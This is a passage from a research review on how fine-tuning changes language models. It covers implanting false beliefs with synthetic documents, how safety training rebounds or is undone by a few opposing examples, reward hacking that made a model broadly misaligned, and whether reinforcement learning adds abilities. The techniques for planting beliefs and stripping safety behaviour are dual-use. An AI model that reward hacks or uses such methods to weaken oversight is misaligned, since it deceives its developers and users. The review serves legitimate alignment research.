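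Across the 24 claims, both prompting and training on synthetic documents changed answers to indirect questions like these. Direct editing mostly failed. It often inserted one consequence of a claim without the others, perhaps because it was designed to change single associations rather than a whole story. The models trained on the documents had seen the claims only in English, but affirmed them just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

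Synthetic documents sometimes have narrower effects. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Those documents concerned contested social questions, so this result may not conflict with the earlier one.

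The next tests challenged the claim. In one, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the false claim. In a third, Claude argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often abandoned the false claims, while models trained on documents kept most of them and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. The claims that document-trained models gave up were mainly ones that contradict basic knowledge, and the researchers put the cake claim in this group.

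More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues inserted six of the claims, including the baking one, into Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. One transcript included the common advice to bake at 350°F but still ended with 450°F. The model changed from one answer to the other during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning their existing beliefs. If so, the result may not apply to models trained to check their own beliefs.

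The model could also have been pretending to believe the claim. To test this, the researchers compared it with a model told to pretend, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The model told to pretend abandoned subtle technical falsehoods and false accounts of past events much more often than the model trained on documents.

The last tests used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a probe to separate true from false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the inserted claims. It usually classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. The most blatant falsehoods were again the exception. But prompting produced the same result, even though prompted models stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence that a claim is deeply embedded.

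For a stricter test, they inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained a probe specifically to tell false statements from true ones, including the inserted ones. They then tested the probe on a fact left out of its training, and it identified most of the false claims. But it may not have been detecting disbelief, because it relied partly on features connected with how normal or surprising something is, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

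### Why some facts resist

The results for synthetic documents depended heavily on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Found by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the pre-training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | None |
| False account of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Mostly held | Two of five |
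| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | All |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | All |

Slocum and colleagues measured the log-probability that the model, before fine-tuning, gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this explained about 60% of the variation in how well fine-tuning instilled a claim. The same model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the results less well.

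A low prior probability is probably only part of the difficulty. A fact such as the law of gravity is also tied to many others that still support the old answer, whereas Johnson's choice of golf league has few consequences outside golf. Under the real law, a planet's year grows with its distance from the Sun raised to the power 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year lasts about 11.9 Earth years. Under an inverse cube law that kept the Earth's year the same, the length of a year would grow with the square of the distance, and Jupiter's would last about 27 Earth years. Many pre-training documents give Jupiter's year as about 12 years without mentioning any law of gravity. Fine-tuning on the new law may barely change what the model learned from them, or from similar passages about moons and satellites.

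This would explain why the gravity claim held in some tests and failed in others. The fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Solving a problem calls for a formula, while criticising a passage prompts the model to compare the law with everything else it has learned about physics. This would also explain why varied documents work better than paraphrases, since they cover more of the neighbouring contexts.

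However, when the researchers pointed out established facts that contradicted an inserted claim, the models generally kept the claim and argued vaguely that both could be true. So related facts do not reliably restore the old answer, even when someone points them out. Facts with many connections to others also tend to appear often in the corpus, and these experiments do not separate the effect of these connections from that of repetition.

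Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic training document stating that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. Surprisingly, the notice weakened the model's belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Training on conversations in which the system prompt told the model to pretend did prevent belief, and the model returned to the true answer when that prompt was absent. This fits the idea that a model learns separate characters, because the training could change the character that pretends without changing the ordinary Assistant.

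### Facts the model has never met

A fact can also be hard to teach when the model has no old answer to replace. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) fine-tuned a model on short factual questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that the model did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had previously known, roughly in proportion to the number of new answers learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this damage, because the model had learned few of the unfamiliar answers by then.

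One explanation is that such examples teach a habit as well as a fact. A model rewarded for answering confidently where it has no information may learn to do so whenever it lacks information. This may be why the models fine-tuned on recent news events, described earlier, still invented details.

A large difference in scale may help explain why synthetic documents succeeded in teaching models about events after the pre-training data ends, while training on questions and answers was slow. A question and its answer give a fact in only one form, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens for each claim and found that belief usually began to appear after one to five million. Their measure of belief was also easier to satisfy for recent events, because the model already found many of the false versions plausible before this training.

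### Larger models and later training

Slocum and colleagues tested open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights and found that fine-tuning instilled false claims at least as firmly in the larger models as in the smaller ones, even though larger models have learned more facts that contradict such claims. Among versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers could fine-tune only on conversations, the largest gave the strongest results.

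Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, obtained a less favourable result with a method that avoids fine-tuning a new model for every claim. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a tagged prompt before each document, then tested it by putting new false facts in the tag. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. It still abandoned the false fact under repeated objections more often than models trained on a single fact. A model with 27 billion weights acted on the new facts about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so by this measure it was mostly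 following an instruction.

The model trained on many facts did keep most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, whereas models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of theirs. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking the models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and places the researchers had made up. Despite this loss, the single-fact models' scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic tests did not change noticeably.

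Even a claim that passes the tests of depth may not determine what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) examined this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Learning to reward hack can make a model broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even in debate and under hostile prompts.

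The model trained on the documents still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning on coding problems that rewarded cheating. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. In models that had not seen the documents, a short instruction during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the misalignment.

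Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model a new association. They trained it on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model judged actions by their consequences markedly more often when answering ethical questions. Training on documents could therefore add a new association, but it failed to break the existing one between cheating and bad character, which presumably came from pre-training.

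The experiment used one model, one set of coding problems and only LoRA, so a larger corpus or full fine-tuning might work better. The documents may also have strengthened the old link by discussing reward hacking at length. Even so, the model's favourable answers about reward hacking did not predict how it would behave after learning to cheat. A developer would need to repeat the tests after any later training to know whether a correction had lasted.

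## Old abilities and habits that return after fine-tuning

To find out what fine-tuning leaves behind when it corrects a behaviour, researchers need models whose inner workings they understand. Large chatbots are too complicated, so *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on artificial tasks.

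### Counting letters

In the main task, the model reads a string of letters and reports how often a particular letter occurs. Jain and colleagues built one kind of model with Tracr, software that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so they knew exactly how it counted the letter *a*. They built the other kind by ordinary training, teaching a network of about three million weights to answer five kinds of question about strings from an artificial grammar, including counting questions. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count *b* instead.

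They varied how much the network had practiced counting *b* before fine-tuning, from one counting question in a thousand to three in ten. They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving every string exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get all of these answers right by counting *a*, as before, and adding one.

Some models did this. In one run, *b* had been rare in pre-training and the shortcut worked on every fine-tuning string. The model scored 100% on new strings with one more *b* than *a*, and 0% on other strings. Its accuracy at counting *a* fell from 100% to 17.5%, so the old ability seemed mostly gone. When the shortcut worked on only half of the fine-tuning strings, the model learned to count *b* properly and scored 98.1% on strings where the shortcut failed.

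### The wrapper

To look for the old ability inside the fine-tuned networks, Jain and colleagues calculated which neurons contributed most to the error at counting *a*, and deleted them. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons revived the ability to count *a* and made the model worse at counting *b*. In the Tracr model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting *a* by over 60%. They also trained probes to predict the number of *a*'s from each layer's output. In most cases, the probes were about as accurate as on the original network. The exception was a network that had rarely counted *b* in pre-training and was then fine-tuned at a higher learning rate.

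Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had left the old ability intact and added a small transformation on top of it, which they call a wrapper. If f(x) is the number of *a*'s in a string x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g adds one. Deleting the neurons that carry out g leaves f. A wrapper could also explain the poor scores at counting *a*, because a model that counts correctly but then adds one whatever the question will always give the wrong answer.

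Sometimes the old ability was available without any deletion. In one experiment, a prompt could use any of three marker tokens to request the number of *a*'s, but fine-tuning on *b* used only one of them. Afterwards, the model could no longer count *a*'s with that marker but counted them perfectly with the other two, provided *b* had been common enough in pre-training. Jain and colleagues compare this to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to do something its post-training taught it to refuse.

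They then retrained the fine-tuned networks to count *a*. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been common in pre-training, and about 3,000 if it had been rare. A network that had only ever learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Training the model to give wrong answers about *a*, in an attempt to remove the ability, made little difference to how fast it returned.

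The paper's summary describes revival after "only a few gradient steps", which understates the training involved. With 96 strings per step, even 100 steps use 9,600 examples. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is also fairly small. The deletions and the alternative markers are better evidence that the ability survived, because neither involved retraining the model to count *a*.

### Twists in children's stories

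Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models of 91 million weights trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with a list of its features, such as dialogue or a plot twist, so the models learned to include these on request. The researchers then used three kinds of fine-tuning to try to remove the ability to write twists, and afterwards trained each model on stories with twists. As a control, they gave the same training on twists to a model that had never seen a story labelled as having one. The table shows the share of stories with a twist at the higher of two fine-tuning learning rates.

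| Earlier training | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with some of these stories labelled as having a twist | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| The same, with requests for foreshadowing changed to requests for a twist | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control: no twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

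Only false labelling brought the share of twists down to the level of the control. Leaving out stories with twists hardly removed the habit, so the fast recovery in the first row is not very informative. The fair comparison is between the second row and the last. After 30 steps, 56% of stories in the second row had a twist, against 31% for the control. At the lower learning rate, the figure was 44%.

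These numbers are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests very small samples, and the classifier that identified the twists was 92% accurate. The loss on stories with twists is more convincing evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

### When the ability was really lost

Fine-tuning did destroy some abilities. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the Tracr model without the shortcut at a learning rate of 0.1, it learned to count *b* perfectly, but they could not revive its ability to count *a*. They could revive that ability when the learning rate was 0.01. When the shortcut worked on every string, the model kept attending to *a* even at the highest rate, presumably because it still had to count *a* to get the answer.

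Another Tracr model sorted the letters in a string and reported the fifth largest. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001 was enough to damage its sorting step, although the same rate had left the counting ability in place. How much fine-tuning it takes to damage an ability therefore depends on how the network carries it out. The Tracr models are unusual, since they had no training before fine-tuning and most of their weights are close to zero. In the networks that had learned to count from data, the old ability returned after fine-tuning at every rate the researchers tried.

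Those learning rates ranged from a tenth to a thousandth of the peak rate in pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning of the Olmo 3 reasoning model used about a sixth of its pre-training peak, and its reinforcement learning used about a three-hundredth. Comparisons across such different models are rough, but ordinary post-training seems to fall in or near the range where the small networks kept their old abilities.

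Attempts to make larger language models forget something show a similar pattern. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), training a model to forget barely changed the internal activity in the first two thirds of its layers, and the change grew sharply only in the later ones. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) suggests that this may be an early stage of forgetting. The paper moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their values after training to forget. For much of the way, the model behaved almost as before. It first stopped reproducing the target text but remained fairly competent about the content, and forgot more deeply only later.

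Fine-tuning may stop a model from producing unwanted text without removing the underlying knowledge. After the treatment in *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), fine-tuning on just 400 ordinary instructions raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 40%. However, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cautions that the results of such tests depend heavily on the retraining data.

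### Fine-tuning as compression

The wrapper explains how an old ability can survive, but not why a model would go back to using it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training because the pre-training corpus is much larger than any later dataset. Alignment here means post-training that makes a model helpful and harmless.

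Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits it takes to encode that dataset. Training on several datasets is then like compressing them all with a single code. To make the problem solvable, they represent each dataset as a tree of binary sequences, with a probability for every branch. They assume that a model can capture this tree perfectly down to some depth and nothing below it, and that this depth increases with the model's size.

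The theorem concerns three datasets: a large one (pre-training), a small one (alignment) and an even smaller one that disturbs the model (later fine-tuning). Let k be the size of the large dataset divided by the size of the small one. As the third dataset grows, the fit to the small dataset changes about k times as fast as the fit to the large one, up to a constant factor:

change in fit to the small dataset ≈ constant × k × change in fit to the large dataset

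Suppose the large dataset has a trillion tokens and the small alignment dataset has a billion, so k is 1,000, and take the constant to be one. If a disturbance raises the loss on the large dataset by 0.0005 bits per token, it should raise the loss on the small one by about 0.5 bits per token. The total increase is 500 million bits for each dataset. The increase per token on the large dataset would be hard to detect, but an increase of half a bit means that the model gives each token of the alignment data only about 70% of its former probability.

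Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, but the stiffer one stretches less. In this comparison, the size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring.

### Problems with the theorem

The theorem assumes that the probabilities in every tree follow a Pareto distribution (a heavy-tailed curve in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare), with the same parameters for each dataset. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are statistically independent, which is doubtful because alignment data and web text are in the same language and cover many of the same subjects.

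A bigger problem is that the theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets together, whereas developers train models on them one after another. Suppose 90% of the relevant pre-training documents continue a prompt with the word A, but only 10% of the alignment examples do, and k is again 1,000. A model that fits all the data at once gives A a probability of about 89.9%, so the alignment data have almost no effect. If the model is trained on the alignment data last, that probability can end up close to 10%.

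The two models also respond differently if the third dataset continues the prompt with A half the time. In the model that fits all the data together, the probability of A falls slightly from 89.9%, which improves the fit to the alignment data. In the model trained in sequence, it rises from 10% towards 50%, which worsens the fit. The intended conclusion holds only for the model trained in sequence, which the theorem does not cover.

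The paper's definitions have the same problem. Ji and colleagues measure fit as a constant minus the compressed length, so a larger value should mean better compression, but they interpret the increases in their theorem as a loss. Small datasets may still be more vulnerable, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects. Resistance is the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to return quickly towards that distribution when further training works against the alignment. The more alignment training the model has had, the faster it returns.

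To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, on three datasets, one each of instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. They saved each model after each third of the data and collected answers from every saved version. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forwards), and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). The loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. The gap was widest at 0.227 backwards and 0.323 forwards, and narrowest at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

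However, the loss depends on how predictable the training text is, as well as on how far the model has to move to match it. If the earlier versions gave more predictable answers, training on those answers would produce a lower loss even if moving the model backwards was no easier. The experiment also compares only versions from within fine-tuning, and does not test returning a model to its state before fine-tuning began.

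Ji and colleagues ran the rebound experiments on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Gemma with 2 billion. The models either continued film reviews from IMDb or answered questions from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The researchers fine-tuned them on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models that had trained on more positive or safe examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended worse than those of models that had trained on fewer. The decline then slowed and levelled off. On the film reviews, the researchers found a similar pattern when they reversed the training order and when they used preference training for the second stage.

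In a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models had a steeper initial fall and a slower later decline. A model with 72 billion weights also showed rebound. More pre-training had a similar effect. Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and the initial fall was faster in those with more pre-training. They found the same trend in an additional test on film reviews, using versions saved after 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens. They did not follow a model through the whole of pre-training and alignment because of the cost.

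### Is there a pull back to pre-training?

These results show that a few opposing examples can undo a lot of alignment training. They are weaker evidence that pre-training makes the model revert, because the opposing examples also train it in that direction. Ordinary training would also produce the levelling-off, because the gradient shrinks as a model fits its new examples, whether or not it is close to its pre-trained state. Larger models often learn more from each example, which might explain their steeper fall.

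The most puzzling result is that the models trained on the largest number of positive reviews ended up the most negative. A tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour would not explain this reversal, because it could at most bring every model back to the same level. One possible explanation is that training on ten thousand positive film reviews also teaches a model how film reviews are written. Negative reviews share most of this style, so a model trained on more positive reviews may be better prepared to learn from negative ones.

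A narrow behaviour may be easier to remove than to build. Training has to establish a new pattern across many prompts to build it, but may only have to weaken a wrapper over the old behaviour to remove it, because the mechanisms for the old behaviour are still there. This explanation doesn't require an ongoing pull back towards the pre-trained state, although pre-training still matters because it supplied those mechanisms.

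Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replicated the rebound and offered a similar explanation. They taught base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to follow instructions, then fine-tuned them in one direction and back again, with 8,192 examples each way. The models returned quickly to their starting behaviour however long the first round had lasted. Models made broadly harmful by training on bad advice returned to normal as readily as safe models became unsafe, so the effect isn't specific to good behaviour.

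Their explanation starts from the prediction term in the gradient, which lowers the scores of the answers that the model currently prefers. Take the simplest case, with one-token answers and no overlap between prompts. Let s be the probability of a safe answer, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the shares of the different wordings among the safe answers, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the shares among the unsafe ones. A step of supervised fine-tuning changes s in proportion to

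s(1 − s) × [ −s Σaᵢ² + (1 − s) Σbⱼ² + D ]

D measures how strongly the training examples favour the safe wordings over the unsafe ones. Huang and colleagues call the terms before it the rebound force. Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time, always with the same sentence, and spreads its unsafe answers evenly over ten wordings. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the model also spreads its safe answers evenly over ten wordings, the force weakens to −0.08. On this account, narrow training is easier to undo because it concentrates the model's answers on a few wordings.

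These terms depend only on the model's current answers, not on the pre-training corpus. The word "force" is a little misleading, though, because D would cancel the other terms exactly if the model trained on its own answers, so there is no net effect unless the model differs from its training data.

Experiments supported the prediction about narrow training. Huang and colleagues taught models to respond safely to harmful requests in four ways: with one fixed refusal, with ten standard refusals, with answers written by another model, and with those answers rewritten in ten styles. Among models that started at the same level of safety, those with the least varied training lost it fastest during further fine-tuning, both on harmful examples and on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The Alpaca result may not be evidence of a pull that acts without opposing data, because Huang and colleagues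 had also used Alpaca to teach the models to follow instructions before the experiment. Training on it again may just have restored what they learned then.

### What remains after a model returns

When further training returns a model to its old behaviour, its weights still differ from the original ones. Huang and colleagues trained models towards one behaviour, trained them the opposite way until they behaved as they had at the start, and then repeated the original training. The models learned faster the second time, and the longer the first round had been, the faster they learned. This was true for safe answers, positive and negative film reviews, and emergent misalignment.

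After harmless examples had suppressed the misalignment, as in OpenAI's experiment, a few steps of harmful training were enough to bring it back.

The first round of training also had a lasting effect on the models' probabilities. In one set of runs on safe answers, Gemma's average log-probability per token on the first-round training data was −1.376 at the start. It was −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal, although the model was no safer than at the start. The last figure corresponds to about 40% more probability per token than at the start. Some of the increase could come from the reversal itself, which used the same questions, but the increase was larger after longer safety training, which would not happen if the reversal simply returned the model to its pre-trained state.

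These experiments used low learning rates and limited data, and Huang and colleagues could not measure their two forces directly in models of this size. Their theory doesn't cover pre-training, so it can't predict how firmly a model holds a habit learned from trillions of tokens. The results also don't show how long a habit added by midtraining would survive later training.

### Which examples undo safety training

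Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, applied the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama and Qwen on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and chose the examples by the size of the gradient that each produced. Large gradients did the most damage to safety:

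| Examples chosen | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen | Harmful requests that succeeded, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middle-sized gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the models closest to their base versions. Llama's KL divergence from its base model was 0.51 after training on these examples and 0.68 after training on examples with middle-sized gradients. The difference was smaller for Qwen, with values of 0.14 and 0.18. Bach and colleagues interpret this as consistent with elasticity.

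Bach and colleagues then checked whether the large gradients pointed from the chat model's weights back towards those of the base model. Among the weights that alignment had changed most, large gradients pointed that way only slightly more than middle-sized ones, and only in the last layer, with no difference in the middle layers. In one part of Llama's last layer, the similarity to the direction of the base model was 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for middle-sized ones. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

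They also found a more ordinary reason for the large gradients: many of these examples had very short answers, such as a category or a single fact. A chat model tends to write at length, so training it on short answers produces large gradients. This training may also make the model more like its base version, because chat training made its answers long, and refusals could weaken along with the rest of the chat style.

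A cleaner test would vary what the models learned in pre-training. Researchers could pre-train two models on corpora that teach opposite habits, fine-tune both to the same behaviour, and then continue training on text unrelated to either habit. If models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training, each should drift back towards the habit in its own corpus. The new behaviour should weaken only when later training works against it if it is merely fragile.

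## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Most of the experiments described so far trained models on supplied examples. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces itself, so it is less clearly able to teach the model anything new. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using the ones it had. The dispute mainly concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks every attempt, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. This training greatly raises scores in mathematics and programming.

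### Pass@k

One attempt per problem doesn't reveal what a model can do occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 6% and its pass@256 is 99.7%. If training raises the first probability to 80% and leaves the second unchanged, pass@1 rises to 41% and pass@256 stays at 99.7%. If training also lowers the second probability to 0.1%, pass@256 drops to 61%, but pass@1 is still 40%, so someone who asks for a single answer would hardly notice the difference.

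### The curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The six mathematics tests, ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems, used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The study also included two coding models and one that answers questions about images.

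The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1). The base models improved faster as k grew, and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model could solve, and solved one that the starting model could not.

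Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run on 2,000 competition problems, and tested the model both on those problems and on new ones of the same kind:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
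| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They concluded that this training makes the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and that the base model sets the limit. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the curve above the base model's at every k. The stronger model can supply steps that the weaker one would almost never try.

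### How much the crossing proves

A model can reach the right answer by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base model benefits more from lucky guesses because its answers vary more. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that looked guessable and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems where its reasoning could be clearly judged, and the trained model had one for four of six. The base model also overtook the trained model on coding problems when given enough attempts, and a guess will rarely pass all the tests on those problems. Guessing probably inflates the base model's scores somewhat,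 but it doesn't explain the whole result.

Guessing is a problem in training too, because rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and concluded that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that it can.

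The loss of coverage was also smaller and less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the 7-billion-weight model, three did very slightly better than the base model at pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test. These results are stronger evidence that none of the algorithms expanded coverage by much than that they reduced it.

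Another weakness of the long run in the table is that it reused its training problems many times. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps went through the 2,000 problems about 29 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only three on new ones, so the model was largely memorizing the training set. The biggest drops in pass@256 on new problems also came after step 150. A run with a constant supply of new problems might behave differently.

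### Problems that never earn a reward

One cause of the limit is the sampling problem common to all reinforcement learning. The most common algorithm in these studies, GRPO, makes several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts will all fail more than 99% of the time.

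*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning provide no training signal, because the model earns no rewards on them. It argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can move the limit at large k. This is plausible, because practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until they start to earn rewards.

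### A few decisive words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise the pass@1 of a Qwen3 base model with four billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They looked for the source of this gain in individual tokens, then tried to reproduce it without changing the base model's weights.

The first method sharpened the base model's output distribution directly, by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. An answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This helped a little on MATH500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME. The approximate sampler also produced more answers that ended in repetition, which may partly explain the failure.

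The second method worked much better. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's token instead. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was alone enough to raise pass@1 to 13.2%.

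The part of the gain that comes from one opening word is hard to call a new ability. The later choices are harder to classify. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7%, so the trained model had learned something about which token to choose there. The base model could carry out the steps that followed, and it wrote 96% of the text. But every inserted token also changed what the base model wrote next, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

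The mixture also kept more variety in its solutions. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The trained model had apparently lost some solutions during training that the base model could still find with a few hints. With 16 attempts, though, the trained model solved 40%, compared with 30% for the base model.

### Tasks built to be new

Ordinary mathematics problems are a poor test of new abilities because the pre-training corpus contains so many similar ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026) instead used invented systems of algebra, whose rules would not have been in the pre-training data. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, and tested them on problems that chain two to five operations.

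If the steps of a problem succeed independently, the chance of solving it is the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, that rises to about 17%. Training on single steps can therefore make a model much more likely to solve a long problem, even without complete solutions in its training data. In the experiments, success on the chained problems tracked the product of the success rates for the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward, which can rise when gains on some kinds of problem outweigh losses on others.

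Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability. They treat a problem as beyond a model when its success rate is below about 2.3%, a threshold they derive from seeing no successes in 128 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the same base model might already have the ability, because with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. The disagreement is partly about how many attempts to allow. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, any model would count as having any ability.

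The choice of threshold matters less for long tasks. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task in about 3.5 of every 100 billion attempts, so no practical number of attempts would produce a solution. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but the ability to finish the task is, for practical purposes, new. Reinforcement learning may therefore be able to teach a model to produce an answer that is improbable because it is long, but an answer that depends on a step the model never takes would still earn no reward.

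### Evidence from longer training

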